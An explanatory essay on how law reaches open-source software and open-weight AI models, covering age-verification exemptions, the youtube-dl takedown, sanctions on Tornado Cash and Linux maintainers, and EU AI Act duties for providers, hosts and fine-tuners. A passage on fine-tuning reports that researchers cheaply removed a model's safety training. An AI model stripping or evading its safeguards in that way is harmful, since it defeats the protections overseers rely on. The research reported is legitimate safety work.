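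The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-051* (2026) is drafted more carefully. The governor approved it on 3 June, and it takes effect in July 2028. It exempts both application developers and operating system providers, covers only commercial app stores, and excludes code repositories. Unlike California's exemption, Colorado's requires that the provider not impose technical or contractual restrictions on installing modified versions. A company that publishes its system's code but locks its phones to reject modified versions would probably not qualify.

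### Whether Microsoft could claim the exemption

California's exemption covers a "person or entity" that distributes free software, not only the free software itself. Novaknown's *California’s ‘Linux Exemption’ May Be Much Bigger Than Linux* (2026) argues that large companies could exploit this. Microsoft gives away PowerToys, a set of Windows utilities, under a licence that lets anyone copy and change it. Google publishes most of Android's source code on similar terms. Read literally, the clause would mean that Microsoft no longer counts as an operating system provider, even for Windows.

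The argument is probably wrong. Apple also publishes open-source software, so all three companies that dominate the market would be exempt, and the act's main duty would apply to almost nobody. Courts usually avoid readings that defeat a statute's purpose. A judge could instead read the clause product by product, so that Microsoft is exempt as the distributor of PowerToys but still covered as the provider of Windows. Novaknown acknowledges this alternative reading. It also found no sign in the committee papers that Microsoft or Google had asked for the wording. As of 1 September, no court or Attorney General had interpreted the clause. Colorado's exemption is also written in terms of the provider, so it has much the same problem.

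A more realistic doubt is whether the exemption covers products that mix free and proprietary software. Valve's handheld game consoles run SteamOS, which is based on Arch Linux but ships with Valve's proprietary Steam program. TechSpot's *California exempts Linux and open-source software from new age verification law* reports that Valve might still have to ask for users' ages. That could depend on whether a court treats Steam as part of the operating system or as a bundled application.

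### Why lawmakers made these exemptions

Two common explanations for why lawmakers exempt open-source software are that they find they can't enforce the law against it and that they decide it does little harm to the law's purpose. If lawmakers exempt whatever they can't control, even dangerous open-weight AI models could win an exemption once enough people have copied them. But if they instead exempt what seems harmless, they will exempt weak models and not dangerous ones, even those that volunteers release.

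Encryption is the best case for the first explanation. The government still thought encryption could do harm. When the White House announced its new policy in September 1999, it also proposed $80 million over four years for an FBI centre to help investigators deal with encrypted evidence. But PGP had been available worldwide for eight years, Canadians and Germans were writing their own encryption, and the government had just lost in the Ninth Circuit. It kept the controls that still seemed useful, including the embargoes, the notice to the NSA and the technical review of commercial products.

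Unenforceability was only part of the reason, however. The same reform also eased the rules for commercial software, even though its makers were easy to find and punish. Thomsen attributes the reforms to lobbying by industry and public interest groups. American companies had been losing sales to foreign rivals, and they had much more influence in Washington than Debian did.

The European case fits neither explanation well. The EU could easily have enforced its rules against foundations, which have addresses, staff and bank accounts. The Eclipse Foundation is even based in Brussels. Legislators also could not have believed that volunteers' software was harmless. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a flaw in Log4j, a free logging library that a handful of volunteers maintained, and it exposed a huge number of companies to attack. Legislators could be lenient with volunteers because volunteers'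 code nearly always reached customers through a company, and manufacturers would be responsible for the code they used.

California legislators left almost no explanation for the exemption. The Senate committee's analysis mentions it only in a footnote and gives no reason. The act had not taken effect, so legislators can't have learned from experience that enforcement was impossible. If they had predicted this, they would still have had little reason to exempt the companies they could reach. The exemption depends on the licence, so it covers Canonical and Red Hat, which have lawyers and revenue, as fully as it covers five volunteers. Streaming services asked for special treatment, but Wicks refused to exempt them. The simplest explanation is that most children use devices from Apple, Google or Microsoft, so exempting Linux barely reduced the act's reach.

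So harmlessness explains California's exemption better than difficulty of enforcement does, although the latter explains a good part of the encryption reform. For AI, the Californian precedent mainly encourages people who release small or weak models. The EU's AI Act already makes a similar distinction by withholding its open-source exemption from models it classes as posing systemic risk. The European solution would be harder to copy for a model that gives dangerous help, because someone can download the weights and misuse them without going through a manufacturer.

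Developers of the most capable open-weight models have more in common with the encryption programmers, whose work the government still considered dangerous when it relaxed the rules almost nine years after the release of PGP. If that history is a guide, model developers can expect relief only after equally capable models are freely available from other countries, and perhaps only after companies with more influence have asked for it too.

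## Enforcement against hosts, companies and named developers

Most of the projects that argued about age laws never heard from a regulator. When someone has enforced a law against open-source software, a hosting company or a foundation's lawyers, rather than the volunteers, have usually given way first. In one case, prosecutors also went after the programmers.

Enforcement can remove code from the internet, slow its development, and lead ordinary people to stop using the program, but these effects don't always occur together. Developers who say the law can't touch open source usually mean only that it can't remove the code from the internet.

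### youtube-dl and GitHub

youtube-dl is a free program that saves copies of online videos. Some people use it to get free music, but reporters and archivists rely on it too. On 23 October 2020 the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents record companies, asked GitHub to remove it, according to WITNESS's *Archivists’ Victory over Overbroad Copyright Claim*. GitHub complied.

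The RIAA filed its request under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the 1998 law that also keeps DVD-decryption tools out of Fedora. Most DMCA requests allege that someone has copied a protected work, but the RIAA's main claim was that youtube-dl breaks YouTube's copy protection. GitHub's *Standing up for developers* (2020) explains that the law bans distributing such tools, including their source code, even if people could use them without infringing copyright. Fewer than 2% of the DMCA requests GitHub processes involve this kind of claim.

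The code was still available from the project's own website, as the Freedom of the Press Foundation noted at the time, and developers put more copies on GitHub and its competitor GitLab, according to The Next Web (2020). The project lost the repository where volunteers reported bugs and reviewed each other's changes, but its changelog still lists new versions on 1 and 12 November, during the takedown. Good download figures for those weeks are lacking, but anyone could still install the program with one command.

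The maintainers found a lawyer at EFF, which had represented Daniel Bernstein. EFF's letter of 15 November, *Takedown of the youtube-dl Repository* (2020), argued that the program doesn't break any protection. YouTube sends every visitor's browser a script that works out where the video is, and youtube-dl runs the same script. The RIAA had also objected to tests in the code that referred to copyrighted songs. EFF replied that the tests streamed only a few seconds, but a maintainer removed them anyway. GitHub restored the project on 16 November, 24 days after the RIAA's request.

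GitHub also changed how it handles claims of this kind. Technical and legal experts now review every credible claim, the project can respond before GitHub removes anything, and GitHub sides with the developer if the claim is ambiguous. It also promised $1 million for developers' legal defence. These rules make it harder for record companies to control projects through GitHub, but they are company policy, and GitHub could change them. Neowin's *GitHub restores youtube-dl repository after DMCA takedown* reported that most of the forks named in the request, which were copies in other users' accounts, were still inaccessible when the main project returned.

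Record companies later had more success with a smaller host. In March 2023 a court in Hamburg ruled against Uberspace, a German company that hosted youtube-dl's website. The site went offline that summer, but the code stayed on GitHub.

### A company that runs youtube-dl for its customers

Yout, a Connecticut company, runs a website that lets people save videos without installing software. According to GitHub's *Yout amicus* (2023), Yout says the service uses a configured version of youtube-dl. Yout sued the RIAA in 2020 to establish that its service was legal, and federal judge Stefan Underhill dismissed the case in September 2022. He held that YouTube's protection counts as effective even if people can get around it, because otherwise the law would not cover any protection that someone had broken (quoted in Complete Music Update, 2022).

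GitHub concluded that youtube-dl was lawful, but a judge refused to declare that Yout, a business built on it, was. The DMCA covers tools as well as services, so publishing the code isn't necessarily safer than selling a service. The main question in Yout's appeal is whether YouTube's script is a protection measure. A ruling that it is would put youtube-dl at legal risk too. The appeals court had not yet ruled when TorrentFreak published *Yout.com Hopes Supreme Court’s Cox Ruling Helps Its Case; RIAA Disagrees*.

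Yout is still an easier target than youtube-dl. The RIAA points to Yout's revenue, its marketing as a recording tool, and its name, which is taken from YouTube's. youtube-dl also uses YouTube's name, but it has no revenue or advertising.

### GitHub accounts in sanctioned countries

American sanctions forbid companies from providing many services to people in certain places. Companies are cautious because the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, can fine them more than $300,000 per violation, even if they didn't know they were breaking the rules.

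In July 2019 GitHub began restricting accounts it linked to Iran, Syria and Crimea. The affected developers lost their private projects and paid features, in some cases without warning or a chance to download their work. GitHub said it based the restrictions on location, not nationality. It left public projects open to these developers, so anyone could still copy the open-source code they had written. The restrictions harmed the developers, who could no longer collaborate in private, and any projects that depended on them. Nobody seems to have measured how much this slowed development.

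An Iranian developer could have moved to another host, but most collaborators were on GitHub. In January 2021, after about two years of discussions with OFAC, GitHub announced that it had received a licence to offer Iranians its full service. Volunteers running a small code-hosting site would have had trouble getting such a licence.

### Russian maintainers of the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel is the part of the operating system that controls the hardware. Thousands of people contribute to it, and a file called MAINTAINERS lists who looks after each part. On 18 October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's most senior developers, submitted a change that deleted about a dozen people from the file, most of them with Russian email addresses. His only explanation was "various compliance requirements". He added that they could come back if they provided sufficient documentation, but he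 didn't say which documents.

Other developers asked which law required the change and who had decided on it, and some proposed reversing it. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, refused. He blamed Russian trolls for much of the protest and said that, as a Finn, he would hardly support Russian aggression, but he did not say which law required the change.

James Bottomley, another long-standing developer, then gave a clearer explanation based on the lawyers' advice. Nobody could be in the file if their employer was on OFAC's sanctions list or was owned by a company on it. He apologised for the project's handling of the matter and explained that much of the kernel's infrastructure and many of its maintainers were in the United States. The rule therefore concerned sanctioned employers, not Russians in general, so a quick search for Russian addresses would have been a poor way to apply it.

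The Linux Foundation, an American non-profit, pays Torvalds and Kroah-Hartman and has assets it could lose to OFAC fines, so its lawyers' advice was enough to make kernel developers act without a court order. In guidance published in January 2025, the foundation suggested that publishing code for everyone is normally allowed, but that collaborating with someone at a sanctioned company, for instance by improving their patch, could count as providing a service. Under that reading, sanctions restrict collaboration on the code much more than the code itself.

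The removed maintainers' code stayed in the kernel. Version 6.12 came out on 17 November, nine weeks after the previous version, the usual interval. The loss of maintainers mainly affected a few drivers, the code that operates particular hardware. Serge Semin, who had written support for chips from the sanctioned Russian company Baikal Electronics, sent the mailing list a long farewell. Other people can take over such drivers, but they probably won't have the same chips at hand.

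Russia's digital ministry talked about building an alternative community with friendly countries. A Russian kernel would be legal under the licence, but it would have the same trouble as the systemd fork on a much larger scale. Russian distributions still build on Torvalds's version.

### Tornado Cash under sanctions

Tornado Cash is a stronger test of what the law can do, because nobody can switch its central program off. It runs on Ethereum, a public ledger for the cryptocurrency ether (ETH), on which anyone can see which address paid which. Tornado Cash hides the connection between payments as follows:

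1. A user picks a fixed amount, such as 1 ETH, and sends it to a shared pool with a coded commitment to a secret number.
2. Other people deposit the same amount, so nobody can tell deposits apart by their size.
3. Later the user submits a mathematical proof of knowing the secret behind one of the deposits, without revealing which.
4. The pool pays 1 ETH to a new address. A *relayer*, a middleman who submits the request for a small fee, can keep the user's other addresses out of the record.

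If 1,000 people have money in the pool, an observer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing who made a withdrawal. A pool with only one person's money in it offers no privacy. The pools are *smart contracts*, programs that run on the ledger without an operator. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024) explains that the developers gave up the power to change the pools in 2020.

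On 8 August 2022 OFAC put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which barred Americans from dealing with it. OFAC said that Tornado Cash had laundered more than $7 billion since 2019, but that figure seems to include nearly everything that passed through it. A Dutch court later put the amount of criminal money at $2.2 billion.

GitHub removed the project's code and suspended its developers' accounts the same day. The main websites went down, and some cryptocurrency exchanges blocked payments linked to the pools. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University who used the code in teaching, soon reposted it on GitHub with EFF's help. In September OFAC said that Americans could copy, publish and discuss the code as long as they didn't make a prohibited transaction. GitHub then restored the project's code, about six weeks after taking it down.

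The ledger was harder to control. Specialist firms called builders assemble transactions into blocks, and Brownworth and colleagues found that 12 of them built about 79% of Ethereum's blocks. When a trial court sided with OFAC in August 2023, some large builders stopped including Tornado Cash transactions, and two builders then produced over half of the blocks that still included them. But a user needs only one willing builder, and earlier research cited by Brownworth and colleagues found that the extra delay was only seconds. The willing builders earned no extra fees from these blocks, which suggests they acted on principle. Users cooperated most with the sanctions, and cooperation weakened at later stages of transaction processing.

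In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled against the sanctions. It held that OFAC may block only the property of foreign people and organisations, and that smart contracts nobody can change are not property because nobody can own them. The judges wrote that "OFAC overstepped its congressionally defined authority," as quoted by Kelly in DL News. The ruling still allowed OFAC to sanction people, and probably also contracts that somebody controls. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025.

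### How far use fell

Brownworth and colleagues compared average weekly activity on Ethereum before the sanctions with activity from then until December 2023. Deposits fell from 1,184 to 307 and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341, a combined drop of 72%. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) measured a shorter period and found that daily deposits fell by 83%.

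Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025) reported the largest fall in Tornado Cash activity in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*. They followed it on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon until June 2025, and found that activity fell by more than 90% on each within a month. BNB Smart Chain and Polygon have weaker ties to American companies than Ethereum does, so this is evidence against the idea that users could escape by switching networks. Cristodaro and colleagues think wallet software shared across the networks carried the restrictions over.

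Some of their Ethereum figures are inconsistent. They give an average of more than 3,800 deposits a week before the sanctions, which would total over 500,000 in the two and a half years from January 2020. Their table shows only about 202,000 for the whole period to June 2025. Brownworth and colleagues' average fits that total much better, so 72% is the safer figure.

The studies also disagree about how much money stayed in the pools. Brownworth and colleagues found that after an initial rush to withdraw, balances in all but the largest-denomination pool rose above their earlier average. Cristodaro and colleagues report that the Ethereum pools held more than 200,000 ETH, lost over two-thirds of it within 18 months and kept shrinking. But subtracting withdrawals from deposits in their table leaves about 148,000 ETH in June 2025, roughly twice what that decline would leave. The pools therefore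 probably held more money than Cristodaro and colleagues suggest. Still, the number of new addresses using Tornado Cash collapsed, and a pool provides less privacy than its number of deposits suggests if only a few people made them.

None of the measures in the 2025 study recovered in the three months after the delisting, although its abstract mentions a partial recovery. People may have found other tools by then or lost the habit. The study had no similar unsanctioned mixer for comparison, so it can't separate the effect of the sanctions from that of the slump in cryptocurrency prices. But a slump doesn't explain such a sudden drop in the week of the announcement.

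In the first eight weeks of sanctions, those who stayed deposited 47,057 ETH from 487 addresses. This was worth $62.6 million at the time, or about $129,000 per address. The websites were gone, but users could still reach the pools by typing commands. Some may have been foreigners with a legal right to use Tornado Cash, but thieves also had good reason to learn the commands. In November 2023 American authorities seized Sinbad, another mixer, which had operators and servers, unlike the Tornado Cash pools. A few months later Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, reported that North Korea's Lazarus Group, one of Sinbad's big customers, was using Tornado Cash again.

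### Alexey Pertsev and Roman Storm

Nobody charged Green for publishing the Tornado Cash code, but prosecutors in two countries charged the people who wrote it, improved it and offered it to the public.

Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev, a Russian developer living near Amsterdam, two days after the sanctions. In May 2024 a court sentenced him to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. According to the Dutch judiciary's summary, Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (2024), the court reasoned that Tornado Cash conceals where money comes from, and that doing this with stolen money is laundering. It held Pertsev and his two co-founders responsible for what the program does because it works exactly as they designed it. The court also found that Pertsev knew about the thefts, because he discussed them in chat groups,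 and that he kept improving the program until his arrest.

Pertsev replied that he couldn't have stopped the criminals, since nobody can alter the contracts. The court answered that if he had wanted the power to act against abuse, he should have built it in. This is the most far-reaching part of the judgment, because engineers at many open-source projects deliberately avoid building in central control, and the court treated that choice as part of the offence.

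According to DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?*, Pertsev's appeal lawyer, Judith de Boer, objects that nobody prosecutes a carmaker when robbers use its car to get away. The comparison leaves out the court's account that Pertsev followed particular crimes in a chat group while making his product more useful to criminals, which a carmaker doesn't normally do. Her other objection is stronger. The pools kept working while Pertsev was in prison, so if he is responsible because he built them, it is hard to see when his responsibility ends.

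The appeal may depend on the website, which the developers could change. *Pertsev Appeal*, by L33tz, relays Bitcoin developer Sjors Provoost's account of a preliminary hearing he attended. Prosecutors had said that most transactions went through the website. The defence replied that this claim was based on 123 records from one relayer in one week. Even if the prosecutors are right, Pertsev could only have shut the website, and a determined thief could have bypassed it. Pertsev has been out of detention since early 2025 to prepare his appeal. When Dutch lawyers discussed the case at an industry event in 2026, the court had not set a date, and the moderator hoped for a hearing in 2027.

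Roman Storm, another founder, lives in the United States. His lawyers argued that he was being punished for writing code, which American courts had treated as speech in the encryption cases. In September 2024, Judge Katherine Polk Failla called that an overstatement and let the case go to trial (Blockworks' *Judge denies motion to dismiss case against Tornado Cash founder*). "The functional capability of code is not speech," she said (CoinDesk, 2024). In her view, laws against laundering and unregistered money transmission regulate conduct for reasons unrelated to suppressing ideas. Her ruling is compatible with Bernstein's case, in which the government had demanded a licence merely to publish. But she gave her reasons on a conference call and planned no full written ruling, according to Coin Center, a policy group that had supported Storm, so other developers got little guidance.

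Prosecutors argued that Tornado Cash was a business whose founders paid to host its website and stood to profit from TORN, a token whose value depended on the service. On 6 August 2025 the jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. It could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions.

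Mayer Brown (2025) concluded from the verdict that developers of mixers should ask a lawyer whether they need a licence. This is sensible advice, but a licence might not have prevented Storm's conviction. Prosecutors had dropped the claim that he failed to register, and the verdict announcement from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*, emphasises that he knowingly moved more than $1 billion in criminal money. The mistrial left prosecutors free to try him again on the other two charges. At the end of September 2025, Storm asked Failla to overturn the conviction.

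Two weeks after the verdict, a senior Justice Department official, Matthew Galeotti, said that writing code without ill intent is not a crime. He added that if software is truly decentralised and its developers never control users' money, the department would not bring new charges against them like the one Storm was convicted on. A later administration can drop this policy.

The law is much more settled for people who hold customers' money. Roman Sterlingov ran Bitcoin Fog, a mixer that took users' bitcoins and returned different ones. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that a federal appeals court upheld his conviction. The appeal was mainly about where the trial was held and whether the tracing evidence was reliable. Storm and Pertsev fall between Sterlingov, who ran a service, and Green, who only published code. So far, courts have held them responsible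 largely because they kept working on something they knew criminals were using.

### Can the law regulate a decentralised project?

People who say that governments can't regulate decentralised projects have a good reply to nearly all of this: the copies survived.

| Case | Point of control | Did the code disappear? | Did development slow? | Did ordinary use fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| youtube-dl, 2020 | GitHub | From GitHub, for 24 days | Briefly, if at all | No sign of it |
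| GitHub accounts, from 2019 | GitHub | Only private projects | For the people affected | Not measured |
| Linux kernel, 2024 | Linux Foundation | No | In a few drivers | No sign of it |
| Tornado Cash, from 2022 | GitHub, websites, exchanges, founders | From GitHub, for about six weeks | Probably | Yes, by about 72% on Ethereum |

The Tornado Cash sanctions cut use by almost three-quarters, even though the code stayed intact. That drop is evidence against the claim that decentralised projects are beyond regulation. Most people reached Tornado Cash through a website or a wallet made by a company, and they stopped using it when the website or wallet stopped working or when using it became a legal risk.

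Tornado Cash was unusually vulnerable to this, though, because a mixer needs many users, and each person who leaves makes it less useful for the rest. youtube-dl works equally well with one user or a million, so if a regulator frightened away 72% of its users, it would still work just as well for the other 28%.

youtube-dl has a different weakness. YouTube keeps changing its website, and a copy of the program from October 2020 would soon have stopped working without updates. The record companies would have done more lasting damage by stopping the developers than by removing the files. The kernel also needs people to keep working on it. Tornado Cash's pools need no maintenance, but the website and the project's governance do, and both ran into trouble after Pertsev's arrest in August 2022. In May 2023 an attacker seized control of the votes that governed the project, and in early 2024 users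 discovered that somebody had slipped code into the website that stole their deposit secrets. It is unclear whether the original developers would have prevented either attack. People who used the pools directly, without the website, were safe from the stolen secrets, and they were also the people the sanctions had affected least.

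## What the law asks of those who release, host or fine-tune open-weight models

Several new AI laws make some allowance for open release, but their drafters mostly had in mind a company that trains a model and runs it on its own servers. An open-weight model instead passes from its developer to a host, and often to strangers who modify it before anyone uses it. These parties have different duties under the laws, and some have none.

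Suppose a company in Lyon trains a language model and posts the weights on Hugging Face under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share them. The student in Lisbon who wrote the photograph program fine-tunes the model on Portuguese court rulings and posts her version. A law firm in Porto installs her version to answer clients' questions. Under the EU's AI Act, the Lyon company is the model's *provider*, because it developed the model and placed it on the market under its own name. The law firm is a *deployer*, someone who uses an AI system professionally. Hugging Face is neither. The student's status depends mainly on how much computing power she used to fine-tune the model.

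### The original developer

The act's rules on models apply to "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the act when enforcing it, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters typically takes about that many operations. Training the Lyon company's model took 5 × 10²⁴, which is 50 times the threshold.

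The provider of a general-purpose model must:

- write technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request
- give documentation to companies that build the model into their products
- adopt a policy for obeying EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training
- appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere.

The open-source exemption removes the two documentation duties and the requirement to appoint a representative. Providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, because the published weights reveal little about that data.

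To qualify, the company must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use, and it must not charge for access. It may sell optional support, but it can't offer the model only on a site where visitors pay or see advertisements. A licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research use or if it requires companies with very many users to request a separate licence, as Meta's Llama licences have done.

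The Commission allows a licence to prohibit uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights and still count as open source under the act, provided the restriction is proportionate. This is more permissive than the Open Source Definition, which forbids any restriction on fields of use. The developer may also verify who is downloading the model, so long as it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. But checks on the developer's own page don't cover copies that other people pass on.

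Volunteers may fall outside these rules. As in the Cyber Resilience Act, a product counts as placed on the market only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, which can include supplying it for free. A hobby group with no business behind it could argue that its model does not meet this test, although the Commission lists uploading a model to a public hub as an example of placing it on the market. If the rules do cover a group, the Commission would usually treat its coordinator as the provider, so a volunteer with no authority over the other contributors might have to answer for the project's copyright policy.

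A foreign developer can also try to withdraw from the EU market. Suppose a company in Seoul clearly excludes the EU from its model's distribution and use, but a customer in Korea builds the model into a product sold in Europe anyway. The Commission would treat the customer as the provider. The Seoul company would be better protected than MidnightBSD probably was by its licence clause in California. But a licence that excludes the EU restricts access, so the customer probably couldn't claim the open-source exemption.

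### Models with systemic risk

The exemption does not cover models that pose *systemic risk*, which the act associates with capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. It then has all the ordinary duties, including the paperwork from which providers of other open models are exempt. It must also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

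A provider may argue that its model isn't dangerous enough for this category, but it can't use the model's safeguards as evidence. The Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risk, and that the safeguards are part of managing it. This matters for open-weight models because users can remove the safeguards.

Counting operations misses some capable models. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in July 2025, was among the strongest open models at the time. Its published size and training data imply about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the threshold. Companies can also use *distillation*, training a small model to imitate a larger one, and the Commission doesn't count the larger model's training towards the small one's total. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk regardless of how many operations its training took, but it first has to identify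 the model and justify the designation.

### The host

Hugging Face has none of these duties for the Lyon company's model. In the Commission's example, when a developer uploads a model to someone else's repository, the model's provider is the developer, not the repository's owner. However, a hub that also runs models for visitors could have duties for that service.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's general law on online services, requires hosts to let people report illegal content. Hosts can lose their protection from liability if they learn of such content and leave it up. The maximum fine under the Act is 6% of worldwide turnover. If a model is illegal to supply, a report about it probably obliges the host to act, but hosts don't have to examine every upload in advance.

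California has a rule specifically for model hubs, the sites that offer model weights or source code for download. From January 2027, a 2025 amendment to the state's AI Transparency Act bars them from knowingly offering a generative AI system that doesn't mark its output as the act requires. The penalty a host would face is less clear. Governor Newsom signed another bill to strengthen the act on 30 September 2026, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). That bill may have changed the details.

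### The fine-tuner and the one-third rule

The AI Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. The European Commission decided that this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

For the Lyon company's model, the line is easy to find:

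5 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations

The student's computing depends on the size of the model and the amount of text. A *token* is a word or part of a word. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those active ones count. If the model has 32 billion active parameters and the student trains it on 100 million tokens, the total is:

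6 × 32 × 10⁹ × 10⁸ ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁹ operations

The threshold is nearly 90,000 times higher. She would need about 8.7 trillion tokens to reach it, far more than Portuguese court rulings contain.

Fine-tuners often don't know how much computing the original developer used. If they can't estimate it either, the Commission sets the cutoff at a third of one of its own thresholds, which is 10²⁵ operations if the original model poses systemic risk and 10²³ otherwise. The student would use about 1/1,700 of even the lower cutoff.

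She therefore has no duties as a model provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning will not trigger these duties, and the guidelines say that few modifications currently reach the threshold. A fine-tuner who did reach it would have to document only the changes and the new training data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission would presume that the new one did too, and the fine-tuner would take on the duties that apply to such models.

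The rule is sensible for the student, who shouldn't need a copyright lawyer to publish a hobby project. It works badly when someone removes a model's safeguards, which takes even less computing than her project. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20. If each example were 1,000 tokens long and the researchers trained the Lyon company's model on all of them ten times, the threshold would be nearly 90 million times the computing they used. Gomes concludes that regulators can't see the changes that matter most for safety.

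That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the one-third computing threshold is only an indication. The Commission's underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk, and removing a model's refusal to help with bioweapons could well qualify. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, also notes that computing is not the only possible trigger. But a fine-tuner who relied on the FAQ could fairly object, since it describes the threshold as the specific test. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose combining the threshold with an assessment of whether the modification introduces or increases risks. This would cover the removal of safeguards, but many more fine-tuners would have to assess their work to find out whether they were providers.

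It is also unclear who is responsible for a small modification. Orrick infers that the original provider is, and recommends contracts that require customers to report their changes, submit to audits and reimburse the provider for any fines. The Lyon company has no such contract with the student and doesn't know that she exists. If it added these terms to its licence, it could lose the open-source exemption.

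Orrick mentions an exception for someone who markets the modified model under their own name. Nearly every fine-tuner on a model hub uploads under their own account, so a broad reading of the exception would make them all providers, and the one-third rule would almost never affect who counts as one.

The Commission's reasoning implies more responsibility for the original developer than the rule suggests. The Commission holds anyone who makes large changes to a systemic-risk model responsible because the original developer can't reasonably foresee how those changes will affect the risk. But a developer can easily foresee that somebody will spend a few dollars removing the safeguards. So if its model poses systemic risk, the developer should probably assess what the model can do without safeguards before releasing the weights.

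The EU's revised Product Liability Directive separately covers civil liability for products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Hacker and Holweg argue that anyone who substantially modifies a model becomes its "manufacturer" under the directive. It excludes free software supplied outside a commercial activity, which should protect the student but wouldn't protect a company that sold her model as part of a product.

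### The deployer

The law firm's duties depend on what it does with the model. If it puts a chatbot on its website under its own name, it becomes the provider of an AI *system*, a working product built around a model. Since 2 August 2026, providers of such systems have had to tell people they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect. Osborne (2025), in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, explains that open-source systems are not exempt from these transparency rules.

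The EU has postponed its stricter rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for most such uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

Once the high-risk rules start, a company that builds a high-risk system must have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a model or component for it, covering the information and technical help the company needs. The act exempts suppliers of open-source tools and components but expressly excludes general-purpose models from that exemption. A recruitment company in Munich could download the Lyon company's open-weight model in an afternoon, but would then need a written agreement with its developer.

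### The bans that began on 2 December 2026

The same amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added two prohibitions that took effect on 2 December, one on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and one on systems that make child sexual abuse material. Open-source systems are not exempt from the act's prohibitions. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts both in the highest penalty tier, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. For small businesses the limit is whichever is lower, so a business with a turnover of €50,000 would face a maximum fine of €3,500.

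A provider breaks the prohibition if it supplies a system intended to produce such material. It also breaks the prohibition if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get the material from it without significant technical modification. The safeguards must work reliably and account for foreseeable misuse, and the provider must correct reported misuse. Examples of safeguards in the regulation's preamble include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse.

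Some of these measures work only on the provider's own servers. The drafters seem to have realised this, because in the preamble they expect providers to monitor misuse only if they still have effective control over the system. When somebody gets around the safeguards, the provider has to take corrective measures that are reasonable for its method of release, with "open-source releases" given as an example. The Lyon company might be expected to fix the next version of an image generator and warn its users, but it couldn't repair copies on other people's computers.

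The original developer's responsibility will depend largely on what counts as a "significant technical modification". If cheap fine-tuning counts, the developer isn't responsible for what fine-tuners do to its model. Otherwise, developers must somehow make image models that resist fine-tuning. The one-third rule doesn't settle this, because it measures computing for another purpose.

A second uncertainty is whether the bans cover weights published on their own. The bans apply to AI systems, and a file of weights is arguably only a model until somebody adds the software to run it. Someone who uploaded a model fine-tuned to undress people in photographs could therefore claim not to have supplied a system. A court might well reject that claim if the page also provided instructions and a ready-made program to run the model.

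Deployers violate the bans only if they use a system to make the forbidden material. A photographer who edits landscapes using an image generator with weak safeguards does not violate them. The act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI privately, so someone who makes such images at home would normally face criminal law instead.

### The Commission's powers

Model providers' duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, and order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a provider with no turnover could in theory owe millions. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

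The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leading models are closed, about recent safety incidents. The office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

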